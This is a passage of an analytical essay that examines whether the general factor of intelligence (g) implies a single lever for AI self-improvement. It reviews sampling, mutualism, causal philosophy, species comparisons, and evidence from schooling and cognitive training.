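This is a one-factor model in which the loading of test j is √p_j. If every test uses two-thirds of the bonds, every pair of tests correlates at 2/3.

Suppose there are 300 bonds and each test uses 200. A person who is one standard deviation above average on the sum of all the bonds is, on average, only 0.06 standard deviations above average on each one. Raising a single bond by one standard deviation adds 0.07 standard deviations to scores on the tests that use it. Raising every test score substantially would therefore require improving many unrelated bonds.

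Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn revived the theory in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009). Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary concluded in a sequel, *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), that the bonds model and Spearman's model are "statistically indistinguishable" but give radically different accounts of how the brain works.

Tredoux argues that because any of Thomson's bonds can contribute to any test, each bond is already a unit of general ability, and Thomson's theory restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point. He is right that the two theories predict the same correlations. But one quantity and 300 unrelated quantities respond differently to an intervention, since raising one bond leaves the other 299 unchanged. His stronger objection is that Thomson's bonds simply add up, whereas the steps of a complex problem depend on one another, and something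 in the mind has to organise them. If the same thing organised the steps in every hard test, it could be a common cause.

Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised three further objections, which van der Maas and colleagues summarise:

- Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although a narrow test should call on few bonds.
- Some apparently unrelated tests correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly.
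- Brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares the rest, although damage to shared bonds should affect many tests.

The 2017 paper expresses doubt that the evidence for these three claims is robust. It also describes process overlap theory, a newer version of sampling theory that Kovacs and Conway proposed in 2016. In their account, a test uses both executive processes, which serve many domains, and processes specific to its own domain.

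Each score in the four-test table could instead be the sum of two unrelated executive processes and one process specific to that test, each with a variance of 1. Any two tests would again share two of their three parts and correlate at 2/3. The general factor would then be the sum of the two executive processes. Although these are unrelated, raising either by one standard deviation would raise all four scores by 0.58 standard deviations, while raising a test's own process would raise only that test's score.

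### Mutualism

To test whether mutual help is enough to produce a general factor, van der Maas and colleagues simulated the development of 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew every limit K separately, so that a person with a high limit for one ability was no more likely to have a high limit for another, and they set every coupling to 0.05. The fully developed abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted them well. The result also held when many couplings were zero and when about 5% were negative, as when two skills compete for practice time. With couplings of 0.08 inside four groups of abilities and 0.02 between groups, the simulation produced four correlated factors with a general factor above them, much like Carroll's hierarchy.

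The general factor in this model is roughly a weighted sum of the limits. Two people can therefore have the same high g, one because of unusually high limits on memory and the other because of unusually high limits on language.

Loadings on the general factor are a poor guide to which ability to raise. In one simulation, the researchers gave the sixteenth ability a strong influence on all the others. In another, they had all the others strongly influence the sixteenth. The sixteenth ability had the highest loading in both. Raising it would improve the others a great deal in the first simulation, but no more than raising any other ability would in the second.

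The couplings also have to stay weak. In the four-ability example, if the coupling is 1/3 or more, the equation has no stable resting point and the abilities grow without bound. Van der Maas and colleagues cite the ecologist Robert May, who called such unlimited growth an "orgy of mutual benefaction". They treat it as unrealistic for people and avoid such values.

### Correlated investment

Van der Maas and colleagues also ran a simulation with all the couplings set to zero and the limits correlated at 0.5. They treat it as the standard explanation of g and describe its cause as one above-average resource "or set of correlated resources". Either cause produces the same data, but a single resource that serves every ability is a common cause inside the person, while separate resources may correlate only because something outside the person affects them all.

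Shalizi describes a case of the latter. Suppose that verbal, spatial and problem-solving ability depend on different parts of the brain and different genes, and that training one does not improve the others. They could still correlate, because nutrition, disease and stress affect all three, and because children who get good verbal schooling tend to get good schooling in problem-solving too. The general factor would then be something like the quality of a child's environment. A developer's budget plays the same role in the AI example, since it explains why some systems do better than others on every benchmark but is not part of any system.

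Raising one ability could also raise others, rather than leaving them unchanged, if greater ability attracts more investment. The 2017 paper explains that the economist William Dickens proposed such a feedback for people. A child who is good at basketball gets better coaching and improves further, and the extra support can extend to other skills. Similarly, a developer whose model sells well to programmers could spend the income on improving the model's mathematics. Better coding would then lead to better mathematics, but only after the developer had paid for that improvement.

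### Why positive correlations guarantee a leading factor

Shalizi argues that finding a general factor adds nothing to finding that the tests correlate positively. He relies on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which implies that if every entry in a correlation matrix is positive, one eigenvalue is larger than all the others, and its component, the leading factor, gives every test a positive weight. Positive correlations therefore guarantee such a factor, whatever caused them.

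The theorem does not determine how much of the variance that factor accounts for, so Shalizi ran simulations. He filled correlation tables for five imaginary tests with random numbers between 0 and 1, discarding tables that no real scores could produce. Across a thousand tables, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average. With random correlations between 0 and 0.5, it accounted for 29%. A factor that accounts for a fairly large share of the variance is therefore weak evidence for a common cause.

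Fitting a one-factor model to the whole table is harder, and Shalizi's first random table failed that check badly. But Thomson's mechanism can produce scores that pass it. Shalizi built 11 tests from 2,766 unrelated abilities, 500 of them in a pool that the tests shared, and generated scores for 1,000 people. One factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and a standard statistical test found no sign that a second was needed, although only three abilities entered all 11 tests. Across a thousand repetitions, one factor accounted for 29% of the variance on average. Shalizi does not offer this as a realistic model of the mind. He notes that real intelligence tests fail the single-factor check, so his simulated scores are closer to a pure case of g than real scores are.

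He also suspects that psychologists partly create the positive correlations by how they select tests. They accept a new intelligence test when it correlates well with established ones, then cite the correlations as support for g. In his first random table, dropping the worst-fitting test raised the factor's share from 56% to 68%. But he concedes that almost any set of mental tests that psychologists give to people will correlate positively. These correlations still need an explanation, because the theorem only explains why they produce a leading factor.

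Defenders of g can also reply that Johnson and colleagues found correlations above 0.95 between general factors from independently built batteries. This result contradicts a remark in one of Shalizi's notes that factors from different batteries would agree only "by sheer luck". It also shows that tests designed by different teams correlate positively with one another, which no theorem guarantees. The batteries may be less independent than they look if their designers all checked new tests against the same older ones, but that alone would hardly explain such close agreement.

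However, the agreement does not favour a common cause over the other mechanisms. If two batteries of ten standardised tests have no test in common, and every pair of the 20 tests correlates at 2/3, the total score on each battery has a variance of 10 + 90 × 2/3 = 70. The covariance between the two totals is 100 × 2/3 = 66.7, so they correlate at 66.7/70 = 0.95. The calculation uses only the correlations between tests, so the result is the same whether the tests sample from one pool of bonds, the abilities helped one another to grow, or the abilities all drew on one shared supply of resources.

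### Observations that could tell the mechanisms apart

Studying the correlations in more detail gives only limited help in identifying the cause. In the 2017 paper, van der Maas and colleagues found that a network of abilities fitted scores on a standard adult intelligence test better than a hierarchy with g at the top. But they had used the same scores to remove insignificant connections from the network, which gave it an advantage. Krakauer looked for a shared mechanism in language models by testing whether the same benchmarks stayed linked from one period to the next after he removed the general factor. The results were mixed. The link between competition mathematics and graduate-level science fell from 0.92 to 0.13, while the negative link between school arithmetic and graduate-level science hardly changed. Even a perfectly stable pattern could also result from correlated investment,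 because developers may keep funding the same abilities together.

Averages over repeated tests might reveal more than correlations do. In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, a notebook he began in 2010, Shalizi suggests that if one factor plus random noise produced the scores, averaging away the noise should leave all the test-takers' scores on a single line, however many tests there are. Thomson's bonds would leave them spread out. But the part of a score that g doesn't explain can also include a lasting skill that only one test requires, and such skills would spread the scores out even if g were real.

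Tests that each measured only one thing would distinguish sampling from mutualism, but such tests may be impossible to build. If sampling is right, tests correlate because each one draws on several bonds, so a test of a single bond would correlate only with other tests that used that bond. If mutualism is right, abilities that developed together would stay correlated however finely psychologists measured them.

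Van der Maas and colleagues say that the strongest evidence against their theory, mutualism, would be a measurable variable that correlates perfectly with g. Researchers have not found one in a century of searching, which weighs somewhat against a single cause, although nobody knows how hard such a variable would be to measure. Van der Maas and colleagues also say that a strong general factor in infancy would be a problem for mutualism, because the abilities would have had little time to strengthen one another. One study found much weaker correlations between abilities in infants aged seven and twelve months than in older children. The critic Gilles Gignac replies that g is already stable from the age of three, which he thinks is too early for mutualism. Van der Maas and Kan dispute his reasoning.

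Interventions separate the mechanisms more directly. Suppose that somebody trains ability A and then tests all four:

- If a common cause lies behind the correlations and the training improves only A's remainder, the other scores stay where they are.
- Under sampling, the tests that share whatever element the training improved go up, and the rest do not.
- Under mutualism, the other three all go up, by less than A.
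- Under correlated investment, only A goes up.

If only A improves, the correlations may still come from either a common cause or correlated investment. Telling these apart requires a different experiment, in which a developer increases the budget but forbids any work aimed at ability D. D will rise with the other abilities if the money raises a common cause inside the system, but not if the developer only paid for each ability separately. A rise in D would not prove a common cause, though, because mutualism also predicts one. Under mutualism, raising the limits of A, B and C by one standard deviation each would raise D by 3 × 0.29, or 0.87.

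The timing of an intervention also matters. Van der Maas and colleagues answer the objection from brain damage by arguing that two abilities can depend on each other during development and work separately afterwards. For example, a person needs short-term memory to learn a skill but not to perform it once it is automatic. Damage to one ability in an adult could then leave the others intact. By the same reasoning, raising one ability in an adult might do nothing for the others, even if all the correlations between them arose because the abilities improved one another during childhood.

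## Why a cause of differences need not be a lever

If researchers identified a single common cause behind a table of correlations, premise 3 would still not follow, because the cause might not be a lever. A stricter definition of a lever than the one used so far has four conditions:

- Somebody can change the quantity.
- Raising it raises every ability in a stated set.
- It does so without separate work on each ability.
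- It goes on doing so beyond the range that anyone has observed.

Suppose a gardener grows tomato plants in a cool greenhouse. Turning up the thermostat makes the plants grow taller, put out more leaves and bear more fruit, without the gardener having to treat leaves and fruit separately. Temperature is a lever over that range, but in a hot enough greenhouse the plants wilt. An intelligence explosion is supposed to take machines far beyond anything anyone has observed, so it depends heavily on a lever that keeps working outside the range where it has been seen to work.

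In AI, a lever could be found in a system's learned competence, its learning process or its maker's resources. Learned competence is what a trained system can already do. A language model that has learned to check its intermediate steps can use that skill in both algebra and programming, so improving the skill could raise both scores. The learning process turns experience into competence. A system that learned more from each example would score no higher today but would gain more from its next round of training. The maker's resources, such as computers, data, money and engineers, affect a system only through what the maker builds with them.

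Test scores measure competence, but any of these could cause the scores to correlate. Ilić and Gignac left open whether their general factor reflected intelligence or only achievement. Part of that uncertainty was whether some models learned better or had simply been given more to learn.

### Lewontin on variance and causes

Geneticists faced a similar problem when they tried to divide human traits between genes and environment. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) illustrates it with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks measures his contribution. But if the first man only prepares mortar for the second to build with, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick does not reveal who contributed more. Genes and environment work together like the mortar mixer and the bricklayer, so nobody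 can say how many centimetres of a man's height come from his genes.

Geneticists therefore ask how much of the variation in height goes with variation in genes. They split each individual's distance from the average into parts:

Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e.

Here Y is the individual's height, m is the population average, G is the average height of everyone with the same genes, and E is the average height of everyone in the same environment. GE is the extra effect of a particular combination of genes and environment, and e is whatever remains. Lewontin objects that this replaces the original question with a different one. All the terms are in units of height, so a small environmental term could mean that environment has little effect on height, or that everyone in the population lives in much the same environment. The result also holds only for the mix of genes and environments in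 that population.

An invented example with two learning algorithms, X and Y, shows how much this matters. The entries are test scores.

| | Small training run | Large training run |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm X | 40 | 50 |
| Algorithm Y | 40 | 80 |

Suppose developers have built four models with each algorithm, three with a small run and one with a large run. Computation accounts for 68% of the variance in the eight scores, the choice of algorithm for 8%, and the interaction between them for 24%, so the algorithm looks unimportant. If developers then gave all eight models a large run, the algorithm would account for 100% of the variance, although neither algorithm had changed. The total variance would also rise, from 173 to 225, even though the developers had removed one source of variation. Lewontin likewise warns that holding either genes or environments constant can make a population more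 varied.

He mainly objected to using heritability, the share of variance that goes with genetic differences, to predict whether an intervention will work. A trait can have a heritability of 100% in one population, and a simple change in the environment can still alter it completely. If it could not, he notes, inherited disorders of metabolism would be incurable.

The analysis of variance does describe how causes work when they simply add up, so that a given change in one has the same effect whatever the value of the other. The one-factor model makes this kind of assumption, because it treats each score as the sum of g and a remainder. But Lewontin argues that a good fit within one population cannot show that causes add up over a wider range. He cites an experiment in which the chromosomes that gave fruit fly larvae the best survival at one temperature often did not do so at another.

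### Interventions and actual difference makers

*Explaining Individual Differences* (Ward, 2023) sets out the philosopher James Woodward's account of causes. Roughly, X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while other factors stay fixed. The intervention must set X directly, cut it off from whatever normally controls it, and affect Y only through X. A company that doubles a model's training computation and hires better engineers at the same time has not intervened on computation in this sense, because the engineers may have raised the model's scores.

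Something can be a cause in Woodward's sense without being a lever. He requires only that an intervention on it be conceivable, so the sun's ultraviolet output is a cause of skin damage although nobody can reduce it. The relation between cause and effect can also hold over only a limited range. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, gives the example of a spring, which stretches in proportion to the force on it until the force is too great.

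Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, takes up John Stuart Mill's puzzle about what, apart from human interests, could justify calling some factors causes and others background when all are necessary for an outcome. Waters distinguishes actual difference makers from other causes. An actual difference maker varies within a population, and its variation accounts for some of the variation in the outcome. In classic fruit fly experiments, many things could have altered the flies' eye colour, but only one gene differed between the flies, so that gene was the actual difference maker. In Ward's example of skin damage, exposure to the sun and use of sunscreen are actual difference makers because they vary between people. The sun's total output is not, because it is the same for everyone.

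A quantity can be a lever without causing any of the existing differences in scores. Suppose a developer trains ten models with the same amount of computation but different text. Their scores differ because of the text, not the computation. Yet ten times as much computation might improve every model's score on every test. Nobody could discover this from the ten models' scores, however many tests the models took.

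A cause of differences between models can also lie outside the models themselves. In the earlier example of correlated investment, developers' budgets affect the models' scores but are not part of any model. If the richest developer bought the poorest developer's model, its scores would stay the same until somebody worked on it. A model that could rewrite its own workings would have no budget there to increase.

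Northcott objects that Waters's distinction depends partly on which population a researcher chooses, because that choice determines which causes vary. This is a practical problem for AI benchmarks. In a sample of every language model since 2019, computation varies enormously and could make a large actual difference. It makes none in the sample of ten, although its effect on any given model is the same in both cases.

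Ward argues that even a uniform cause can help explain differences. Her example is a photograph of a striped dress that went viral in 2015, which some people saw as blue and black and others as white and gold. Everyone was looking at the same image, so its colours were not an actual difference maker. But when researchers shifted the colours away from the blue–yellow range typical of daylight, the disagreement almost disappeared. Ward therefore counts something as a cause of variation if intervening on it could reduce the variance while the distribution of unrelated factors is held fixed. By this definition, computation could explain the differences between the ten models after all, because without any training computation they would all score at chance. But a quantity that can reduce the differences between scores may not be able to raise them all.

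### Differences between people and processes within a person

A general factor describes how people differ from one another, but premise 3 needs something that can change within one system. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and Van Heerden (2003), in *The theoretical status of latent variables*, argue that a model of differences between people does not establish what happens inside any one of them. They imagine Albert Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, tries out rules in working memory, remembers how to add, realises that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes 13. General intelligence does not appear among these steps. The concept was designed to explain why one person answers more questions correctly than another.

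A defender of g could reply that g is a property of the steps, such as the capacity of working memory, rather than a step of its own. That may be true, but testing it requires evidence about how individuals change. In simulations described by Borsboom and colleagues, Peter Molenaar and colleagues gave each imaginary person a different mental structure, with one factor for some and two or more for others. A model with one or two factors fitted the differences between these people extremely well, even though most of them had some other structure.

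A difference in height, by contrast, has the same effect whether it is between two people or within one person on two occasions. For example, Einstein in platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller person. Borsboom and colleagues accept that intelligence could work like height, but a factor analysis of many people, each tested once, cannot show that it does.

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that if the general factor, g, causes test scores, then changing one person's g must change that person's scores. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that a person's position on g is only relative to other people. If g follows a bell curve, John's score of 1 means only that 84% of the population score lower. His score would fall to 0 if he became less able, but also if everyone else improved by one standard deviation while he stayed the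 same. Similarly, Vincenzo Nibali won the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France because he finished first, and he would have lost it if somebody else had cycled faster.

Borsboom finds this purely relative interpretation unsatisfying, because psychologists who look for genes for intelligence are looking for something within people. But he argues that the statistics do not force anyone to accept the stronger interpretation. The same applies to language models. A model's position on a general factor falls when better models enter the sample, even though nothing inside it has changed. Self-improvement requires a system to solve problems it could not solve before, and a better position relative to other systems does not guarantee that.

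### Humans and chimpanzees

Some proponents of an intelligence explosion reply that g was never their main evidence. It describes differences among people, whereas they want to explain what separates people from chimpanzees. By their account, humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only three times as large, yet people learn engineering, physics and a vast range of other subjects they have no instincts for. They argue that somebody trying to build the first aeroplane should similarly ask how birds stay in the air. Measuring whether the fastest pigeons also make the tightest turns might reveal a general factor of pigeon flight, but it would not explain how pigeons fly.

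The reply is right that g leaves out whatever everyone shares, so what makes people so unlike chimpanzees might barely show up in intelligence tests. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, describes a chimpanzee as "a smaller brain running the previous generation of software". Chollet, an AI researcher, had argued that there is no general intelligence because every known intelligent system is specialised, humans included. MIRI answers that humans can solve much more general problems than an octopus can, which is why people have walked on the Moon.

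To explain what "more general" means, MIRI compares several ways of predicting a sequence of coin flips:

- A fixed rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others.
- Laplace's rule of succession, after M heads and N tails, gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a probability of 1/6. It can learn the bias of any coin.
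- A person can also recognise a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule would settle on a probability of 1/3 for heads at every flip, while the person would soon predict each flip with near certainty.

Predictors can therefore be more or less general, but these ones don't differ in how much they have of any one quantity. A person who spots repeating patterns has a method that Laplace's rule lacks, and more data or faster arithmetic would not supply it. Predictors can be ranked from less to more general even if each step up the ranking comes from a different improvement.

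The gap in ability between humans and other species, unlike g, provides evidence that many abilities can be raised together. MIRI points out that human brains work well in many environments for which natural selection did not prepare them. Evolution did not select our ancestors for number theory or spaceflight, so whatever changed in the human lineage raised those abilities without separate work on each. That is hard to explain if abilities can improve only one at a time.

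The gap between the two species is much weaker evidence for a single quantity. Proponents themselves describe the difference as an unknown number of new mental algorithms, improvements to old ones, bigger brains and other resources. In one of their illustrations, smithing, steering a ship and fighting with a spear all require quick correction of movements and plans built out of smaller routines. The cerebellum might do more of the correcting and the cerebral cortex more of the planning. Improvements to both would help with all three activities, but one could have evolved without the other. Two species differ in many ways at once, and we can't tell from a single gap between them how many of those differences mattered. The earlier example of models from 2023 and 2025 has the same weakness, because their coding and translation scores rose together, possibly for separate reasons.

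Some of the gap also comes from accumulated knowledge. MIRI notes that someone in 1517 would not have recognised the design of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. People had much the same brains in 1517 as in 2017. MIRI considers the gap between humans and chimpanzees similar but much larger, which is reasonable because chimpanzees have not built up comparable knowledge. But space probes reflect what a civilisation has learned as well as what its members' brains can do.

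Comparing many species gives better evidence than comparing two. Scott Alexander argues in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that humans outperform chimpanzees, chimpanzees outperform cows and cows outperform frogs at a wide range of mental tasks. He says research by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and others suggests that this depends fairly directly on how many neurons each animal has, and perhaps partly on the length of its childhood. He makes an exception for specialised instincts, such as navigation in birds, and adds that humans do not beat chimpanzees at everything.

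The number of neurons is at least a definite quantity, and a steady relation across many species would be harder to dismiss as coincidence than one large gap. However, Alexander himself says that brain size, the opportunity to learn and the efficiency of the connections between brain regions all matter. Species can differ in all three at once, so comparing species without changing the number of neurons alone doesn't show how much of the difference each one causes. A trend that ends with humans also doesn't establish what a further increase would do.

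### Strength, steroids and shared architecture

Alexander was responding to a claim on Twitter that arguments for an intelligence explosion require Platonism, meaning belief in some pure essence of intelligence. He replied that concepts are bundles of useful correlations. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at boxing, wrestling, lifting weights and so on. These facts usually go together, so one word can stand for them all. The word is less useful for comparing Tyson with Arnold Schwarzenegger, since each might win at different things.

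By this standard, intelligence is as legitimate a concept as strength. Alexander reports a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and a correlation of 0.76 between the grip strengths of people's two hands. He also mentions that the chess champion Garry Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test. Although that is unremarkable for the best chess player in the world, it is very high for someone whose fame came from a single game.

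Useful correlations can have very different causes, as Alexander's explanations of strength show. Ageing weakens all the muscles, but nobody can make an old person young. Athletes have strong arms and strong legs partly because they train both, which takes separate work. Steroids help all the muscles grow, so they come close to being a lever. All three help make arm strength and leg strength correlate, and nobody could tell from the correlation which was responsible.

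He puts the genetic share of adult variation in IQ at about 70% and the correlation between brain size and intelligence at about 0.2. Squaring the correlation gives 4% of the variance, but Lewontin's warning applies here. Human brains differ far less in size from one another than from frog brains, so brain size could account for little of the variation in intelligence among people and still matter a great deal between species. Similarly, the 70% figure does not determine how much a change in environment could raise anyone's intelligence.

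Alexander's best-known example is a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only a strong person can open it. Whoever opens it can take the steroids and become stronger still. This "strength explosion" requires no essence of strength. Alexander concludes only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, and says that whether one will happen is a separate question.

The example succeeds on those terms, but it works because the box contains steroids. If it held a spring-loaded hand exerciser instead, someone with a strong grip could open it and develop an even stronger grip, but their legs would get no stronger. Grip strength and leg strength would be just as correlated across the population as before. Steroids strengthen the whole body because of how they act on muscle, which someone would have to learn by giving people steroids. In Alexander's version for AI, the box contains computer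 chips, and a system that designed better chips would make larger systems possible. His argument then depends on what larger systems can do, rather than on correlations.

A critic answered him in the same year with a "football quotient", an overall score for dribbling, shooting and other skills. Such a score could predict much about human players and might even work for basketball. But GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, might do very well on a written football test and be unable to take the physical one. A trained monkey would fail the written test but might manage some of the physical one. The critic argued that human g depends on shared architecture. Nearly everyone has working vision, long-term memory, language and control of their limbs, so people differ mainly in how well these parts work. AI systems can lack whole parts. At the time, GPT-4 had no long-term memory store, and an agent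 that learned to mine diamonds in the video game Minecraft could not build a house because it could hardly see. It would make little sense to ask whether GPT-3 is more intelligent than a self-driving car.

The missing parts matter because a general factor among people describes variation within one architecture, so it can't be used to predict what adding a new part would do. Developers have since given language models vision, memory and tools, so those examples are out of date. But adding a memory store to give a model long-term memory is separate work on that ability, even if the model's existing skills help it use the memory well.

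However, shared architecture does not fully explain g. It explains why everyone can take the same tests, but not why people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Everyone could have the same parts while the quality of each part varied independently, and the scores would then be uncorrelated. To explain the correlation, one defender of Alexander's position proposed that each person's brain uses much the same design of neuron throughout, and that this design varies from person to person. A slightly better neuron would then improve vision, memory and language together. The same defender suggested that raw computation and efficient software could play a similar role in AI. In that case, more computation might improve many abilities even in systems with different architectures, but it would not enable a system without a camera to see.

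## What happens to the general factor when human abilities are raised

The one-factor model makes a prediction that experiments on people can check. If a treatment works only by raising g, each test should gain in proportion to its loading. Suppose researchers give three tests before and after a training course that is meant to raise g by half a standard deviation:

| Test | Loading | Predicted gain | Observed gain | Observed gain ÷ loading |
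|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| Reasoning | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Memory | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.25 |

The observed gains count against the idea that the course worked through g, because scores rose most on the test least related to g. The average gain alone would not show this, because it is 0.30 in both columns.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, prove a general version of this proportionality test. Let T be 1 for people who receive a randomly assigned treatment and 0 for everyone else, and let E(X_i | T) be the average score on test i in each group. If the one-factor model holds, and if T is unrelated to the scores among people with the same g, then for any two tests i and j

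[E(X_i | T = 1) − E(X_i | T = 0)] / λ_i = [E(X_j | T = 1) − E(X_j | T = 0)] / λ_j.

In the table, these quotients are 0.125, 0.50 and 1.25, but they should all be equal. The same rule applies to anything else that is related to the scores only through the factor, including later events. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied it to a life-satisfaction questionnaire by comparing the answers of people who later died during the study with those of people who survived. They found strong evidence that no single underlying satisfaction factor accounts for the link between the answers and mortality.

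A treatment that fails the test may act on particular skills, on several factors, or on both g and particular skills. Even if a treatment passes, it may not have raised a single underlying quantity. In the earlier example of correlated investment, a larger budget raised all four scores by exactly the amounts their loadings predict, although the developer had paid for each improvement separately.

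### Schooling

People with more schooling score higher on intelligence tests, but children who score higher also tend to stay in school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 28 studies that each used one of three designs to separate the effect of schooling on scores from this tendency.

| Design | Who is compared | People | IQ points per extra school year |
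|---|---|---|---|
| Control for earlier ability | People with similar early test scores but different amounts of schooling | 51,645 | 1.2 |
| Policy change | People who did and did not have to stay in school longer under a new law | 456,963 | 2.1 |
| School-age cutoff | Children born on either side of the date that decides when they start school | 107,204 | 5.2 |

The average gain across all three designs was 3.4 points, or 0.23 standard deviations. The cutoff design gives the largest estimate, but Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether those gains last into adulthood. The smallest estimate is disputed because early tests measure ability imperfectly, so of two teenagers with the same score, the one who goes on to university was probably slightly more able to begin with. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that the effect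 of higher education shrinks once the analysis allows for this, and questions whether there is any effect at all.

The gains from basic schooling are broad. In the cutoff studies, scores on tests of reasoning, memory and speed rose by 5.1 points, about as much as scores on tests of vocabulary and general knowledge (5.4). But scores on tests of material that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic, rose by 6.2 points, while scores on other tests rose by 3.8. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not determine whether schooling raises g, because most of the studies reported separate test scores without calculating a general factor.

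Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, had data that let them try. Their 1,091 participants were born in 1936, and most had taken an intelligence test at school in Scotland at the age of 11. At about 70 they took ten varied tests, and parallel analysis of the scores supported one general factor. The researchers then compared three models, all of which controlled for the score at age 11:

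- In model A, schooling affects the ten tests only through g.
- In model B, schooling affects g and also has direct effects on some tests.
- In model C, schooling has direct effects on tests and no effect on g.

Model C fitted best, scoring 53,496 on the Akaike information criterion, against 53,506 for B and 53,515 for A. Lower scores are better, and the criterion penalises extra complexity. Schooling had direct effects on seven tests, the largest on a memory test. It had no detectable effect on three tests of short-term and working memory: repeating digits backwards, rearranging letters and numbers, and reproducing spatial sequences. These three also load on g, so a rise in g should have improved them.

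Ritchie and colleagues conclude that schooling improves specific skills, which is the most natural reading of their data, but the margin is narrow. All three models fit almost equally well in absolute terms, with an RMSEA of 0.060 or 0.061. When the researchers adjusted each test at age 70 directly for the score at age 11, model C's lead over B fell from 9.9 points to 1.8. They also acknowledge that schooling might have raised g in early adulthood and the gain could have faded over the following decades. Uneven gains are also always compatible with some rise in g if other effects cancelled it on the tests that didn't improve, though nobody has suggested why schooling would make people worse at repeating digits.

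*Contribution of IQ in young adulthood* comes closer to the opposite result. Among older adults, education accounted for 7.6% of the variance in a general factor, and for 3.6% after adjustment for earlier IQ. The most educated group was still 0.41 standard deviations above the least educated. However, a person's estimated general factor score rises when several of their test scores rise, whether or not a single cause raised them. An association between education and the factor score therefore fits both model A and model C.

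### Retesting and rising scores across generations

The simplest way to raise a test score is to take the test again. Scharfen, Jansen and Holling (2018) cite an earlier meta-analysis of 75 samples in which people scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on retesting. A year of schooling raises scores by about the same amount on average, but few people would conclude that retaking a test increases intelligence as much as a year of school does.

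Te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier (2007) examined whether such gains follow the loadings. They pooled 64 studies with 26,990 participants and, after statistical corrections, found a correlation of −1.0 between a test's loading and its gain. The gains also did not carry over to other mental tests. The perfect correlation is partly due to the corrections, since the earlier practice studies they review found correlations from −0.08 to −0.86. A treatment that worked through g alone would produce a correlation of +1, but all of these correlations are negative.

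Correlating gains with loadings is a looser check than the proportionality test and is easy to misread. If the vocabulary, reasoning and memory tests in the first table had gained 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54, the correlation would again be −1, even though every score had risen by about half a standard deviation. The correlation measures only how the gains are distributed across the tests. To judge whether an intervention improves everything, we also need to know how large each gain is and whether people can do anything new outside the test room.

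The Flynn effect is the rise in average intelligence test scores from one generation to the next. Te Nijenhuis and van der Flier (2013), in *Is the Flynn effect on g?*, pooled 11 comparisons with 16,663 people and found a correlation of −0.38 between tests' g loadings and their score gains. Their paper *The secular rise in IQs in the Netherlands* also found small to modest negative correlations in two Dutch test batteries. The size of the correlation depends on the method. Te Nijenhuis et al. (2014) describe a reanalysis of one dataset in which correcting for increased guessing on hard questions moved the correlation to −0.82.

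*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost four million people tested between 1909 and 2013. Scores rose by 0.41 IQ points a year on tests of reasoning with new material, 0.30 on spatial tests and 0.21 on tests of acquired knowledge. Over fifty years, that comes to about 20 points for reasoning and 10 for knowledge. All the broad abilities in the analysis rose, but at such different rates that a rise in g alone is unlikely to explain the gains. Nobody can attribute them to one cause either, because schooling, diet, health and familiarity with tests all changed over the same century.

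### Working-memory training

Working memory is the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, as in mental arithmetic. It correlates with reasoning ability, and some psychologists have proposed it as the single cause of g. If they are right, training that enlarged working memory should improve performance on many tasks unlike the trained ones, an effect psychologists call far transfer.

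*Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) analysed 145 experimental comparisons from 87 publications. The most informative experiments gave the control group some other activity, so that both groups expected to improve. In these experiments, according to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, trained people gained about 0.8 standard deviations on the trained tasks or near copies of them, 0.3 on other working-memory tasks, and less than 0.1 on average on nonverbal ability, verbal ability, reading and arithmetic. Across studies, larger gains in working memory did not go with larger gains in these other abilities.

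Two earlier meta-analyses had found small to medium gains in reasoning. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Training of intelligence*, Melby-Lervåg and Hulme criticised them for leaving out eligible studies, ignoring differences between the groups before training, and failing to separate active control groups from groups that did nothing. Research on other kinds of training supports the third criticism. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, found that chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory training all seemed to have small to moderate benefits for children, but that the benefits were smaller in better experiments.

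In the randomised trial *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, people aged 18 to 40 trained their working memory online for six weeks, while a second group trained processing speed and a third had no contact with the researchers. The memory group did better on several intelligence tests afterwards, but the other two groups improved by a similar amount because everyone was taking the tests for the second time. A study without these comparison groups could have wrongly credited the gains to memory training.

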